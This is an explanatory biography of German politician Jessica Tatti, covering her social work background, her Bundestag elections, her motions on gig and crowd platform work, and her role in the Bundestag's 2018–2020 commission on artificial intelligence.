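# Jessica Tatti: from social work to labour policy in the Bundestag

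## From social work to the Bundestag

Jessica Tatti (born 1981) is a German politician and former social worker who sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from October 2017 to March 2025. She was first elected for Die Linke (The Left), the country's socialist party, and won a second term in 2021. In October 2023 she announced that she would follow Sahra Wagenknecht, one of its best-known members, out of the party. She then joined the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht (BSW), which Wagenknecht and other former Die Linke politicians founded in January 2024. Tatti sat on the Committee on Labour and Social Affairs and took part in the Bundestag's commission on artificial intelligence, which ran from 2018 to 2020. In the February 2025 election she headed the BSW's list in the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg, but the party fell short of five per cent nationally and won no seats.

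### Youth work and refugee services

Tatti earned a bachelor's degree in social work at the Protestant University of Applied Sciences in Ludwigsburg, just north of Stuttgart. Universities of applied sciences train people for particular professions. A German social work course combines psychology and education with a good deal of law, since much of the job is helping people claim their legal entitlements.

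In 2010 she moved to Reutlingen, a city south of Stuttgart, and went into municipal youth work, which in Germany is a separate occupation from child protection. Youth workers run youth centres and holiday programmes or meet teenagers where they already spend their time, but have no power to compel them to take part. A teenager who comes to play table football may later ask for help with a job application, a debt or trouble at home.

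Tatti's last job before parliament was in refugee social services, with the Esslingen district association of the Arbeiterwohlfahrt (AWO, "Workers' Welfare"). The AWO grew out of the labour movement in 1919 and is one of the large non-state welfare organisations that deliver much of Germany's social care. Public authorities pay for a service and keep legal responsibility for it, while an organisation such as the AWO employs the staff. Tatti had moved from a city service to a charity, but both jobs followed public rules and relied largely on public money.

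Refugee social workers do a lot of paperwork. They explain letters from the asylum authority, enrol children in school, find language courses and doctors, and deal with the job centre once a refugee may work. Much of their remaining time goes to housing, because refugees who have left the district's shared accommodation have to compete for flats with everyone else. Kaiser's *In close proximity, yet grasping the bigger picture* profiles the head of the equivalent service in the nearby district of Tübingen, who has run a team of 32 since September 2017. Most of the team work in "integration management", which means advising individual refugees over a longer period on work, language and daily life. Tübingen's service belongs to the district office, and the AWO's in Esslingen may have been structured differently, but their clients had very similar problems. Tatti later joined the committee responsible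 for many of the rules these social workers handle every day, especially those on basic income support.

### The 2017 election

Each voter in a Bundestag election has two votes. The first goes to a candidate in one of 299 constituencies, and the second to a party's state list, a ranked set of candidates for one of the sixteen federal states. The second vote decides how many seats each party gets. In 2017 Tatti stood both in the Reutlingen constituency and on Die Linke's list for Baden-Württemberg. Of the state's 587 candidates, 205 stood both in a constituency and on a list, according to *Wahl zum 19. Deutschen Bundestag am 24. September 2017* (2017), SPD Baden-Württemberg's brochure of election-night figures from the state statistics office.

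Tatti had no realistic chance of winning the Reutlingen constituency. She took 6.2 per cent of first votes, while the Christian Democratic (CDU) candidate took 40.8 per cent. The CDU won all 38 constituencies in the state, so none of her party colleagues there won one either.

The table compares Die Linke's result in Reutlingen with its state and national results. The Reutlingen figures are preliminary. The state and national figures are final and come from *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Wahl zum 19. Deutschen Bundestag am 24. September 2017* (Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg, 2017) and *Wahl zum 19. Deutschen Bundestag am 24. September 2017* (Der Bundeswahlleiter, the federal returning officer, 2017).

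| Die Linke, share of valid votes | First votes 2013 | First votes 2017 | Second votes 2013 | Second votes 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reutlingen | 4.0% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Baden-Württemberg | 4.2% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Germany | 8.2% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 9.2% |

Small parties usually do worse on first votes than on second votes, because some of their supporters give the first vote to a candidate who might win. Across Baden-Württemberg, Die Linke's share of first votes was one percentage point lower than its share of second votes. In Reutlingen, Tatti's share of first votes was a tenth of a point higher than the party's share of second votes. According to the preliminary figures, hers was the only one of the 38 constituencies where Die Linke did better on first votes.

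A tenth of a point is a small difference. Reutlingen voters also had fewer candidates to choose from on the first vote than parties on the second, which raises every candidate's share. But that cannot be the whole explanation. In neighbouring Nürtingen, Die Linke's candidate faced even less competition from minor candidates, who took just 0.2 per cent of first votes, and still finished 0.7 points behind the party. Tatti seems to have done a little better than a Die Linke candidate in the region normally would, though this did not affect whether she was elected.

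### How the state list works

Tatti entered the Bundestag through Die Linke's state list in Baden-Württemberg. Before an election, each party holds a state assembly where members or their delegates vote on who goes on the list and in what order. Voters can only accept or reject the whole list, so a candidate's chances depend largely on the place she wins before the campaign begins. According to SPD Baden-Württemberg, women made up half of Die Linke's list in 2017, compared with a third of all list candidates in the state.

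Der Bundeswahlleiter set out the stages of that year's seat calculation. The returning officer first divided the Bundestag's basic 598 seats among the states by population, then divided each state's share among the parties there by second votes. A party that had won more constituencies in a state than its second votes justified kept the extra seats. To stop these seats from distorting the result, the returning officer enlarged parliament until every party's total matched its share of the national second vote. Each party's seats were then distributed among its state lists, broadly in proportion to the second votes each list had won.

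In 2017 the Bundestag grew by 111 seats to 709. Die Linke won 69 seats, only five of them in constituencies. The other 64 members, including Tatti, entered through state lists.

Die Linke's Baden-Württemberg list won 380,727 of the party's 4,297,270 second votes, or 8.9 per cent, which corresponds to roughly 6.1 of its 69 seats. The party won no constituency in the state, so its seats there went to list candidates in order, and a candidate needed to be in about the top six. The same calculation for 2013, when the party had fewer votes in the state and 64 seats in all, gives 4.6. Die Linke's modest gains among voters in the south-west were therefore worth roughly one more seat.

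A member who enters the Bundestag through a party list has the same rights as one who wins a constituency. The seat belongs to the member, so a party cannot take it back even if it expels them. Tatti relied on this in 2023, when she left Die Linke and refused calls to resign from the Bundestag.

### The 2021 election

Tatti won her second term in 2021 much more narrowly, for reasons that had little to do with her or with Reutlingen. Die Linke's share of the national second vote fell from 9.2 to 4.9 per cent, below the five per cent a party normally needs to get list seats. The electoral law of the time made an exception for parties that won at least three constituencies. Die Linke won exactly three, two in Berlin and one in Leipzig. If a few thousand voters in eastern Germany had chosen differently, the party would have missed that threshold and Tatti would have lost her seat. Instead, it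 received its full proportional share of 39 seats, and Tatti again entered through the Baden-Württemberg list.

Constituencies commonly had several members under this system. tünews' *Tübingen constituency without representatives in Berlin* lists four for Tübingen, which neighbours Reutlingen, after the 2021 election. Only one can have won the constituency, so the others must have entered from party lists. A later reform capped the Bundestag at 630 seats and ended the guarantee of a seat for constituency winners, who now enter only if their party's second votes cover the seat. In February 2025 the CDU candidate in Tübingen came first but did not get a seat, and the constituency was left without a member.

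Tatti served to the end of the term, so her membership ended on 25 March 2025. An outgoing Bundestag stays in office until the new one meets, and EveryPolitician, a database of office-holders, dates another member's seat in the same parliament from 26 October 2021 to 25 March 2025. Some biographical entries instead end Tatti's membership on 23 February 2025, which was election day.

### What a member of the Bundestag can do

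Most rights in the Bundestag belong to organised groups of members. The most important is the parliamentary party (*Fraktion*), which needs at least five per cent of all members. It receives public money for staff, names members to committees, has guaranteed speaking time and can put its own texts on the agenda. Die Linke cleared the threshold easily in 2017. After the 2021 election five per cent meant 37 members, and the party had 39, so it would lose that status if three members left. Members who are too few to form a parliamentary party can ask the Bundestag to recognise them as a group (*Gruppe*), which has fewer rights.

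Much of the Bundestag's detailed work takes place in committees, most of which correspond to a government ministry. The parliamentary parties fill the seats in proportion to their size, so the governing coalition has a majority in committee as well as in the chamber. Tatti's committee, Labour and Social Affairs, handles employment law, pensions and basic income support. When the Bundestag refers a proposal to it, the members discuss it, sometimes hear outside experts, and then recommend that the full chamber pass or reject it.

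Tatti was in opposition for both of her terms, and two instruments matter most for an opposition member. One is the motion (*Antrag*), which asks the Bundestag to adopt a position, very often that the government should bring in a certain law. A motion is not a bill, and even if one of this kind passes, it does not legally bind the government. Opposition motions rarely succeed, because the coalition votes them down. The opposition uses them to put a worked-out alternative on the public record and to make the other parties vote on it.

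A minor interpellation (*Kleine Anfrage*) is a set of written questions to the federal government, which has to answer in writing, in principle within two weeks. The Bundestag prints the questions and answers, usually without debate. This lets a small party get unpublished official figures with little effort, such as how many people a rule affects or how often an authority has enforced it. Politicians and journalists then use the answers in speeches, newspaper reports and later motions.

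A single member cannot table either of these. Both need the support of a parliamentary party or five per cent of the members, and the printed text typically lists individual members' names followed by that of the parliamentary party. Tatti's name on a motion therefore shows that she put it forward with colleagues, though she may not have written all of it.

### Works councils and co-determination

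German labour law gives employees a say at work through the works council (*Betriebsrat*), which the staff of a workplace elect from among themselves. The Works Constitution Act allows one in any workplace with at least five permanent employees of voting age, but employees have to initiate it, and many smaller firms have none. Unlike a trade union, a works council represents everyone in the workplace, whether or not they are union members, and cannot call a strike.

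A works council's powers vary with the subject. On some matters the employer only has to inform or consult the council before acting. The employer needs the council's agreement on matters subject to co-determination (*Mitbestimmung*), such as the scheduling of working hours and the introduction of technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree on such a matter, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Legislators wrote the rule on monitoring equipment in 1972 with far simpler machines in mind, but it now covers much ordinary office software and is the main reason works councils come up so often in German arguments about artificial intelligence at work.

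All of this applies only to employees. A courier who delivers meals through an app, or someone who labels images online for a few cents each, may legally be self-employed. They then have no works council to vote for and no right of co-determination, even if the app assigns every job, sets the price and records how long each delivery takes.

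## Her proposals on platform work and social security

Tatti sat on the Committee on Labour and Social Affairs in both her terms. In the first, she was also her parliamentary party's spokesperson for "Arbeit 4.0" (work 4.0), a German catchphrase for the changes that digital technology brings to working life. Her best-documented work in that role was on platform work, meaning paid jobs that people get through an app or website. Germans usually divide it into gig work, done in a particular place, such as delivering meals or cleaning flats, and crowd work, done online from anywhere.

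### The questions of 2018

In autumn 2018 Tatti and other members of Die Linke tabled a minor interpellation of 26 questions on platform work. Much of the labour ministry's reply, published as the Bundesregierung's *Fragen zum Crowdworking und der Gig-Economy* (2018), describes missing data. The Federal Statistical Office collected no data on platform work, and the government had no reliable figures on how many people did it, how many of them were self-employed or how many belonged to a union. It cited one survey that put crowd workers at no more than 1 per cent of the working population and another that put them at 12 per cent. The *Crowdworking Monitor*, a survey funded by the labour ministry, put the figure at up to 5 per cent of eligible voters.

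Tatti and her co-signatories were suspicious of the *Monitor*, in which nearly 40 per cent of respondents reported earning €1,000 or more a week. They asked whether the government believed this and whether an online survey could support such conclusions. The government found the figure plausible because the respondents included programmers and consultants, and about a quarter of them worked more than 40 hours a week through platforms. In the same reply, it wrote that most crowd workers only earned something on the side. Both statements could be true of different groups, but the available surveys were too weak to show how large each group was.

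The government could say much more about the law. Authorities and courts decide whether someone is an employee by how the work runs in practice, whatever the contract calls the worker. They look above all at whether the platform gives instructions and fits the worker into its own organisation. Employees have the full protection of labour law, while self-employed people have no co-determination, paid leave, sick pay or minimum wage and have to pay for their own insurance. The government announced no new legislation and wanted more research first.

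### A party position in 2019

Die Linke's *Gute Arbeit und soziale Sicherheit in der Plattformökonomie* (2019), a position paper dated 25 June, lists Tatti as the member responsible but sets out the position of the party's working group on labour, social affairs and health.

Much of it is about ratings. Delivery platforms split the job into small steps, record each one and combine the results with customer feedback into a personal score. Couriers with higher scores may get better hourly pay, more jobs or more convenient shifts. German law identifies employees mainly by their "personal dependence" on someone else's instructions. Die Linke wanted to add two criteria, economic dependence and *sachliche Abhängigkeit*, roughly "material dependence", which arises from technology and the organisation of work. For example, an app that assigns shifts by score can steer couriers without a manager giving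 orders.

The party then sorted platform workers into three groups. The law would treat gig workers as employees unless someone showed otherwise. Well-paid programmers, designers and lawyers who found clients online would stay self-employed. People who are formally self-employed but depend economically on one client or platform would fall in between. German law already classes them as "employee-like persons", and the party wanted to give them paid leave, health and safety protection and co-determination. The pension insurance authorities would check in advance which group a worker belonged to.

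The paper proposes an employee data protection act that would also cover self-employed platform workers. Unions could take platforms to court over their standard terms, especially those on prices and electronic monitoring. Platforms would also have to provide a protected online space where workers could talk to one another, or pay for someone else to build it. The party had not yet decided whether the self-employed should have minimum fees.

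### The gig work motion

In January 2020, Tatti, Ferschl and colleagues (2020) put their proposals on gig work before the Bundestag in *Gute Arbeit und soziale Sicherheit für Gig-Worker bei der ortsgebundenen Plattformarbeit*. Their main example was the meal delivery company Deliveroo. After its couriers in Cologne founded a works council, the company switched entirely to self-employed riders. It stopped supplying equipment and contributing to social insurance, and the riders lost paid leave and sick pay.

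The motion has four demands:

- The government should present a bill making gig workers, as a rule, employees of the platform operator. In proceedings over a worker's status, the platform would have to prove that the person was not an employee.
- Within a year, it should examine how the legal concept of an establishment (*Betrieb*) could fit work organised through an app, so that gig workers could elect works councils and unions could reach them.
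- Platforms should report all the business they arrange, including who earns how much through them.
- The state should collect reliable data on platform work.

The signatories openly wanted to end the "lean" platform business model, which they believed was profitable only because workers paid for the vehicles and equipment that competitors had to buy themselves.

In 2020, a courier delivering meals by bicycle under a contract that called her self-employed might break her wrist and be unable to ride for a month. The platform would owe her nothing unless she could establish that she was really an employee. She could ask the federal pension insurer to determine her status for social insurance, though its ruling would not settle her status in labour law, or she could sue in a labour court. Either way, the platform would hold much of the evidence, such as how the app assigned jobs and what a poor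 rating did. The service-sector union ver.di said in its statement for the committee's later hearing, included in the Bundestag's *Materialien zur öffentlichen Anhörung von Sachverständigen* (2020), that the working relationship usually ends altogether after such a challenge.

Under the motion, the same courier would be presumed to be an employee unless the platform proved she was self-employed. The platform would owe her sick pay, paid leave and the minimum wage, and would pay its share of her social insurance. She might still have to sue if it refused to pay, but she could win without having to reconstruct how its app worked. Her position in works council elections would remain unclear, because the signatories asked only for a review of that issue.

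### The crowd work motion

Tatti, Ferschl and colleagues (2020) took a different approach to online workers. In their September motion, *Gute Arbeit und soziale Sicherheit für Crowd-Worker bei der ortsungebundenen Plattformarbeit*, they accepted that most of these workers were self-employed and tried to protect them without changing that.

The paper supported minimum pay, a question the party had left open in 2019. The hourly rate would be the statutory minimum wage plus a percentage for social insurance and for business risks such as illness, holidays and time spent finding work. All clients, wherever they were based, would owe this rate to people working in Germany, and someone would have to record the hours. The paper did not set the percentage. At 40 per cent, the 2020 minimum wage of €9.35 would give an hourly rate of €13.09. A click worker who labels a picture every 20 seconds for three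 cents makes €5.40 an hour. To reach €13.09, the client would have to pay about 7.3 cents a picture.

Tatti and colleagues also wanted to bring employee-like persons under the Works Constitution Act and to make clear that an online platform can be a workplace. A self-employed person would count as dependent on a platform once it provided a third of their income, instead of half, as was already the rule for artists, writers and journalists.

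Competition law was another obstacle, because self-employed people who agree on prices can be guilty of forming a cartel. The motion would have allowed collective agreements for those who were economically dependent or directed by algorithms, for instance by exempting anyone with a turnover below €100,000 a year. It also proposed a binding arbitration body for disputes with platforms, online access for unions and, like the 2019 paper, a right for unions to sue. Neither motion set rules for the ratings themselves, so a worker with an unfair score would have had to rely on arbitration or on a union challenging the platform's terms.

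### The hearing of November 2020

The Bundestag referred both motions to Tatti's committee on 10 September 2020, more than seven months after she and her colleagues had tabled the first. On 23 November the committee questioned experts for an hour and a half by video link. The experts included Orry Mittenmayer, a former Deliveroo courier who had helped found the Cologne works council.

The reversed burden of proof won the clearest support from the union side. Johanna Wenckebach, who headed the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut, a labour law institute close to the unions, argued that workers could hardly ever prove their status because they could not see how a platform rated them or distributed work. She added that the reversal would solve only part of the problem, since people in insecure jobs often cannot afford to sue or do not want to risk losing their work. The metalworkers' union IG Metall made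 the same argument in writing. It also reported good experience with an ombuds office it had set up with several platforms, and said the office had settled most of its cases by agreement.

Holger Schäfer, an economist at the employer-funded Institut der deutschen Wirtschaft, made the most detailed case against the motions. He compared a platform to a flea market, whose operator also sets rules without becoming the stallholders' employer. The comparison suits a site where tradespeople quote their own prices, but is much less convincing for a delivery app that sets the fee and assigns the job. His objection to hourly minimum pay is harder to answer. A click worker who needs 40 seconds per picture instead of 20 would be entitled to about 14.5 cents, twice as much as the faster colleague, and the client could not know the cost in advance. Beginners might then get no work at all. The Confederation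 of German Employers' Associations (BDA) also warned that minimum fees would keep newcomers out, and added that most self-employed people did not want to be employees.

The federal pension insurer has no obvious stake on either side and would have had to apply the new rule. In its statement to the Bundestag, it called the blanket classification of gig workers inappropriate because platforms differ too much. It also expected the reversed burden of proof to cause more work and more disputes. Officials would first have to decide whether a job was gig work, and then whether the person was an employee.

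Six of the seven written statements on the two motions criticised that boundary, including those from Wenckebach, ver.di and IG Metall, who shared most of Tatti's aims. Enzo Weber, a labour market economist, pointed out that employee status depends on whether people take instructions, not on whether they work in a fixed place. IG Metall noted that many platforms offer both online and offline tasks. Figures the government gave Tatti in 2018 had already suggested this overlap. In the *Crowdworking Monitor*, just under a third of platform workers did only offline tasks, just under a fifth did only online ones, and the rest did both.

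A court case from the same weeks illustrates the difficulty. On 1 December 2020 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who took small jobs through a platform had been its employee, after two lower courts had decided against him. Wenckebach called him a crowd worker, while ver.di's statement used the case as an example of gig work. Under Tatti's motions, whether the law presumed him to be an employee would have depended on which label applied.

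### The committee's vote and the Greens' alternative

On 13 January 2021 the committee recommended that the Bundestag reject both motions. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Arbeit und Soziales* (2021) records the votes and each party's reasons.

| Parliamentary party | Gig work motion | Crowd work motion |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | against | against |
| SPD | against | against |
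| AfD | against | against |
| FDP | against | against |
| Greens | abstained | for |
| Die Linke | for | for |

The CDU/CSU accused Die Linke of attacking the problem "with the bazooka" and predicted that platforms would leave Germany. It preferred to let courts decide case by case and noted that the man in the December ruling had earned €1,750 a month for a 20-hour week. The Free Democrats (FDP) cited a study in which 99 per cent of platform workers did the work as a sideline. Other surveys suggested that far more people depended on it. In one that Schäfer had discussed, 3.6 to 4.7 per cent of the population did crowd work and 1.6 per cent relied on it as their main source of income, which would be at least a third of crowd workers. Schäfer considered the survey's sample unreliable, but the committee had little better data.

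The Social Democrats (SPD), who governed with the CDU/CSU, came closest to Tatti's position among the parties that voted no. They praised the quality of the motions and agreed that platforms could be a gateway to false self-employment. But they found the split between gig and crowd work unconvincing and the minimum pay impractical. They also rejected the idea that gig workers were generally employees, and wanted to shift the burden of proof instead. Their labour minister, Hubertus Heil, had already presented an outline for legislation.

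Two months later, the Greens published their own version, *Soziale Mindestsicherung für Gig-, Click- und Crowdworker ermöglichen und stärken* (Müller-Gemmeke, Hajduk and colleagues, 2021), a single motion covering all platform workers. It shared many of Die Linke's demands, including minimum fees, collective agreements for the self-employed, access to works councils and online access for unions. It differed mainly in how a worker would get employee status. The burden of proof would pass to the platform only once the worker had produced some indications of employment. To help them decide, courts would have a longer list of legal criteria, such as the level of the fee and whether the person had essentially one client. Clearly independent workers could opt out of the status check if they were covered by social insurance.

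This gave couriers less than Tatti's motion did, because they would still have to present some evidence of their own. But nobody would first have to decide whether they were gig workers.

### Social insurance and basic income support

The 2019 position paper went further on social insurance than either motion. Die Linke wanted everyone who works, including the self-employed, to pay into the statutory schemes from the first euro they earn and to gain rights in return. The schemes would cover unemployment, illness, disability, old age, long-term care and accidents. Clients or platforms would pay half the contributions, as employers do.

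Experts who disliked the gig work motion were more sympathetic to this approach. The pension insurer argued that once all self-employed people had compulsory cover, their legal status would no longer decide whether they were insured. Weber proposed that platforms collect the money by automatically transferring a percentage of each payment to the worker's personal account, from which it would go to the national insurance system. The BDA objected to opening unemployment insurance widely to the self-employed, because contributors would then be paying for failed businesses.

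People without enough insurance or income rely on basic income support. During Tatti's second term, the Bundestag replaced the unpopular Hartz IV system with the *Bürgergeld* ("citizen's benefit") from January 2023. Die Linke wanted higher payments and an end to sanctions, which are benefit cuts for claimants who miss appointments or refuse work. Its parliamentary party, to which Tatti then belonged, abstained when the bill first passed in November 2022 and voted against the final version two weeks later, after the government had made concessions to the CDU/CSU.

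### The EU directive and Germany's delay

The European Union has since adopted the reversed burden of proof in its Platform Work Directive of October 2024. Member states must presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. A platform that disagrees has to prove the opposite, as the Bundestag's research service explained in 2026. The rule resembles the Greens' motion more than Tatti's because it depends on signs of control and applies to both online and local work.

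Several other provisions of the directive overlap with Die Linke's demands. According to slides by the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (2026), platforms must regularly tell authorities how many people work through them and with what status. They must also provide a digital space where workers can communicate unobserved, and workers gain a right to an explanation of certain platform decisions. The directive goes well beyond Tatti's motions in regulating automated management, but it doesn't set minimum pay for the self-employed.

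None of this is evidence that she influenced it. The reversed burden of proof was an old idea by 2020. Germany had already abolished a similar presumption in its social insurance law, and ver.di's congress had voted for a new one in 2015.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (Angene, 2026) reports that the German government confirmed in May that it was working on the legislation. A week before the deadline, the labour ministry told the public broadcaster rbb that it did not yet have a draft bill, according to *Deutschland verfehlt EU-Frist für besseren Schutz von Lieferfahrern* (Politikexpress, 2026). The ministry promised one soon but gave no timetable.

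The argument over food delivery has moved on to subcontractors. Some couriers are now employed by an intermediary company instead of the platform. In autumn 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, called for a rule requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support such a rule in *Employees without Employers*. Sell (2026) recounts in *Die Essenslieferdienste waren auf der Tagesordnung im Bundesrat* that its advocates point to the meat industry, which already has a similar ban on subcontractors. Tatti's gig work motion did not mention subcontractors, but its wording, that gig workers are as a rule employees "of the platform operators", might have covered these couriers too.

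Conditions have not improved in the meantime. Jaruszewski (2026), in *Keine fairen Arbeitsbedingungen bei Bolt, Wolt, Uber und Lieferando*, reported the latest ratings by Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on pay, contracts and similar criteria. Lieferando had become worse within a year, and Wolt, Bolt, Uber and Uber Eats were as poor as before. Schäfer (2026), in *Plattformarbeit*, again called the case for new rules empirically weak.

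### Data workers

In July 2026 Die Linke returned to online work with a minor interpellation on people who produce and check data for artificial intelligence. *Arbeitsbedingungen und psychischer Gesundheitsschutz von Datenarbeiterinnen und Datenarbeitern* (Zerr, Meiser and colleagues, 2026) describes workers who label images, correct the output of language models or screen violent videos. Many work from home through subcontractors or crowd work platforms. A former worker from Kenya told a Bundestag committee in April that she had earned about $250 a month, often without a contract, and had developed panic attacks from the material she had to view.

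Tatti was no longer in the party or the Bundestag by then and had no part in these questions, but two of the signatories, Pascal Meiser and Doris Achelwilm, had also signed her motions in 2020. Some of the questions covered topics she had also raised. Zerr and colleagues asked about false self-employment, automated performance scores and whether Germany's law on the EU directive would cover data workers. They also asked how many people in Germany do data work. Tatti had asked a similar question about crowd workers in 2018.

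## Her part in the Bundestag's AI commission

While Tatti was working on her platform motions, she took part in the Bundestag's commission on artificial intelligence, which ran from 2018 to 2020. It was an *Enquete-Kommission*, a body the Bundestag sets up to study a large subject that falls under several committees. Such a commission hears evidence, debates a text and gives the Bundestag a report with recommendations. It cannot pass or amend laws, and the government is free to ignore its recommendations.

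Half of the members come from parliament and half from outside. The parliamentary parties also choose the outside experts, who vote on the text like everyone else. Germany had several official bodies working on AI at the time. According to a discussion printed by FIfF, an association of computer professionals, the Digital Council and the Data Ethics Commission belonged to the government, while the Enquete commission advised only parliament.

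Daniela Kolbe of the SPD chaired the AI commission, which had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. The commission did much of its work in six project groups, on the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two of the members, counted 94 meetings. The commission published its report on 28 October 2020 as Bundestag paper 19/23700. It is about 800 pages long, with 71 dissenting opinions (*Sondervoten*) from members on parts of the text, and six replies to them.

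### Tatti and Butollo

Tatti represented Die Linke in two project groups, "AI and the economy" and "AI and work, education, research". Her deputy in both was Florian Butollo, a sociologist whom the party had nominated as an expert. His staff page at the Weizenbaum-Institut, *Prof. Dr. Florian Butollo*, lists a doctoral thesis on industrial change in China and later research on work with AI. After the commission ended, he advised the labour ministry on algorithmic management, which is software that does some of a manager's tasks, such as assigning work or checking how fast people do it.

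It is less clear whether Tatti was a full member of the commission itself or a deputy, because both could hold regular places in the project groups. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists all 19 experts by party, including two for Die Linke, Butollo and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig. If the parties divided the seats for members of parliament in the same way, Die Linke had two of those as well. But three of its politicians held regular places in the groups: Tatti, Anke Domscheit-Berg and Petra Sitte. Hoffmann (2020), in *Nicht besonders clever*, describes Sitte as a full member, so at least one of the other two was probably a deputy.

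In each of Tatti's groups, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD had filled eight of the 13 regular places with their own politicians and experts, and Die Linke had one. The experts did not have to follow a party line, and their backgrounds varied widely. In the group on work, Lothar Schröder had sat on the national executive of the union ver.di until 2019, and Susanne Dehmel was an executive at Bitkom, the digital industry's association. Still, Tatti could not add a sentence to the text without support from several other parties.

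### What the work group found

The group on work met from October 2019 to mid-2020. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), its chair, René Röspel of the SPD, called the effects on work and employment the central theme. The Bundestag published a summary of the group's results dated 7 September 2020, three days before it referred Tatti's two platform motions to committee. The summary covers only the majority's position, because members could add dissenting opinions only in the final report. It does not attribute any view to Tatti.

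So few companies had AI that nobody could yet measure its effect on employment. In 2020, 6 per cent of companies in Germany used it or were introducing it, and 22 per cent said they were testing it or planning to. The group therefore looked at earlier waves of automation, in which new jobs had always more than made up for the lost ones, though many people had to move into different kinds of work.

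The group then questioned its own comparison, because AI might affect cognitive work, which had so far been fairly resistant to automation, and it was uncertain whether enough new jobs would follow. It also thought that sudden job losses and a shortage of skilled workers could occur at the same time, because people who lost their jobs might lack the skills employers wanted. It recommended monitoring individual industries regularly, together with employers' associations, unions and research institutes, and providing long-term funding for studies inside companies.

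The majority expected AI to reduce dangerous, heavy and repetitive work. It also thought that AI that helps people could easily end up taking decisions away from them. A warehouse worker may well find it useful to wear a headset that suggests where to go next. But if the headset also times every step and her employer expects her to follow each suggestion, she works under closer control and her own experience counts for less.

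Health and safety caused less concern. Sascha Stowasser, who headed an institute for applied work science, told the group in January 2020 that the existing laws were sufficient for AI. The group reported his view that only the detailed technical rules needed updating, for instance on data glasses and smartwatches.

### Works councils and learning systems

Its most specific proposals concerned works councils. The right of co-determination over monitoring equipment applies when an employer introduces or changes a system. But a learning system can keep changing as it processes new data, without anyone deciding to alter it. A works council might agree to a shift-planning program that seems fair and find a year later that it gives the worst shifts to the people who rarely object.

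The group therefore wanted employees and their representatives to have an effective say from the moment a company defines what a system is for and how to configure it, and to stay involved while the company uses, evaluates and further develops it. Works councils would also gain influence over the workload that results from working with machines, and the right to initiate training as well as co-determine it. Since few works councils can judge such systems alone, they would have easy access to outside experts, paid for by the employer or the state.

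The group also wanted people to keep making personnel decisions. It said employers should not use automated programs to analyse data that people cannot consciously control, which might include involuntary facial movements in a video interview. Suppliers and users of recruitment software would have to ensure that the data were of high quality and that the system did not discriminate. Applicants would have to be told that a company was using AI, for what purpose, and by what logic it used their data.

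The commission's final report gave a legal reason for keeping people involved in public authorities' decisions, in text that Schröder and Röspel reprint in their selection for trade unionists. Courts must be able to review these decisions. Where the law leaves officials room for judgement, a court needs to know their reasons, and a neural network could not supply them. Full automation was therefore possible only where the law expressly allowed it and prescribed a fixed result. For example, a program could calculate a benefit from a set rate, but could not decide alone whether a particular jobseeker should get a training course.

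The commission was less certain about software that only advises officials. It thought a law might be necessary if studies showed that officials typically followed the recommendations, because the software would then be restricting their freedom to decide. That would matter in a job centre, where a caseworker with little time might accept nearly every recommendation.

### Disagreements and gaps

One dispute was over how to classify risky systems. The Data Ethics Commission had proposed grading algorithmic systems by how much harm they could do, with stricter rules for the higher grades. A majority of the work group thought companies could use a similar scale, provided they also examined the benefits. According to a footnote in the summary, which does not name the objectors, the scale was controversial in both the group and the full commission.

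The group hardly discussed the future of social insurance. It wrote that it had run out of time and suggested that another body take up the subject. Die Linke already had detailed plans for social insurance in its 2019 position paper.

Schröder later compared the commission's report with 21 demands that ver.di had made on AI. He judged that the report fully met 15, partly met four and did not meet two. Those fully met included early involvement of employees and support for works councils. Those partly met included an employee data protection act and making platforms pay into social insurance, both of which Die Linke had also proposed. The two unmet demands were state-supported part-time training and protection for whistleblowers.

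Schröder had helped write the report, so he was partly grading his own work. Some of his full marks mean only that the commission shared an aim, such as the demand that AI create more jobs than it destroys, which no commission can guarantee. His partial marks are more informative, because he had good reason to present the result to union members as a success.

### Her own position on AI

In her known public positions, Tatti treats AI and related software as a labour question and does not address the wider risks or safety of advanced systems. The main texts are the 2019 position paper and her two platform motions. Several of their demands overlap with the work group's proposals, especially that workers need to know how a system assesses them. But the group mainly wanted to strengthen works councils where they already had a legal role, while Tatti also wanted to extend them to people who were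 not employees.

The commission itself said little about more powerful AI. It concentrated on learning systems that were already in use or seemed realistic within a few years. Two years before the release of ChatGPT, it wrote that no existing system came anywhere near human abilities and that this was very unlikely to change in the short or medium term. The commission favoured strict requirements only for high-risk uses and warned against treating all AI with suspicion, but it did support a ban on autonomous weapons, according to Schröder's comparison.

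### Why Die Linke abstained

Every other parliamentary party approved the final report, but Die Linke abstained. Sitte, its deputy parliamentary leader, gave the reasons in a press release quoted by Hoffmann. She said the report lacked proposals for basing AI development on a different European idea of social and democratic values. She argued that it defined Europe's path only through competition with the United States and China, and she objected to this focus on *Standortlogik*, roughly "the logic of national competitiveness", which judges a policy by whether it attracts business and investment.

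These were Sitte's words, and she also spoke for the party on the report more generally. She summed up for the party when the commission presented its work on 28 September, and she was the party's only speaker in the hour-long debate on 5 November, recorded in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung* (2020). Tatti was not among the 15 speakers in that debate.

Members of Tatti's other project group had disagreed in a similar way. They discussed ideas including support for start-ups, test areas for new products, ambitious "moonshot" projects, and shared data for companies. According to a footnote in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), a minority wanted public support only for AI that served the common good. This is close to Sitte's argument, but the footnote does not identify the minority, which may have included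 members from other parties.

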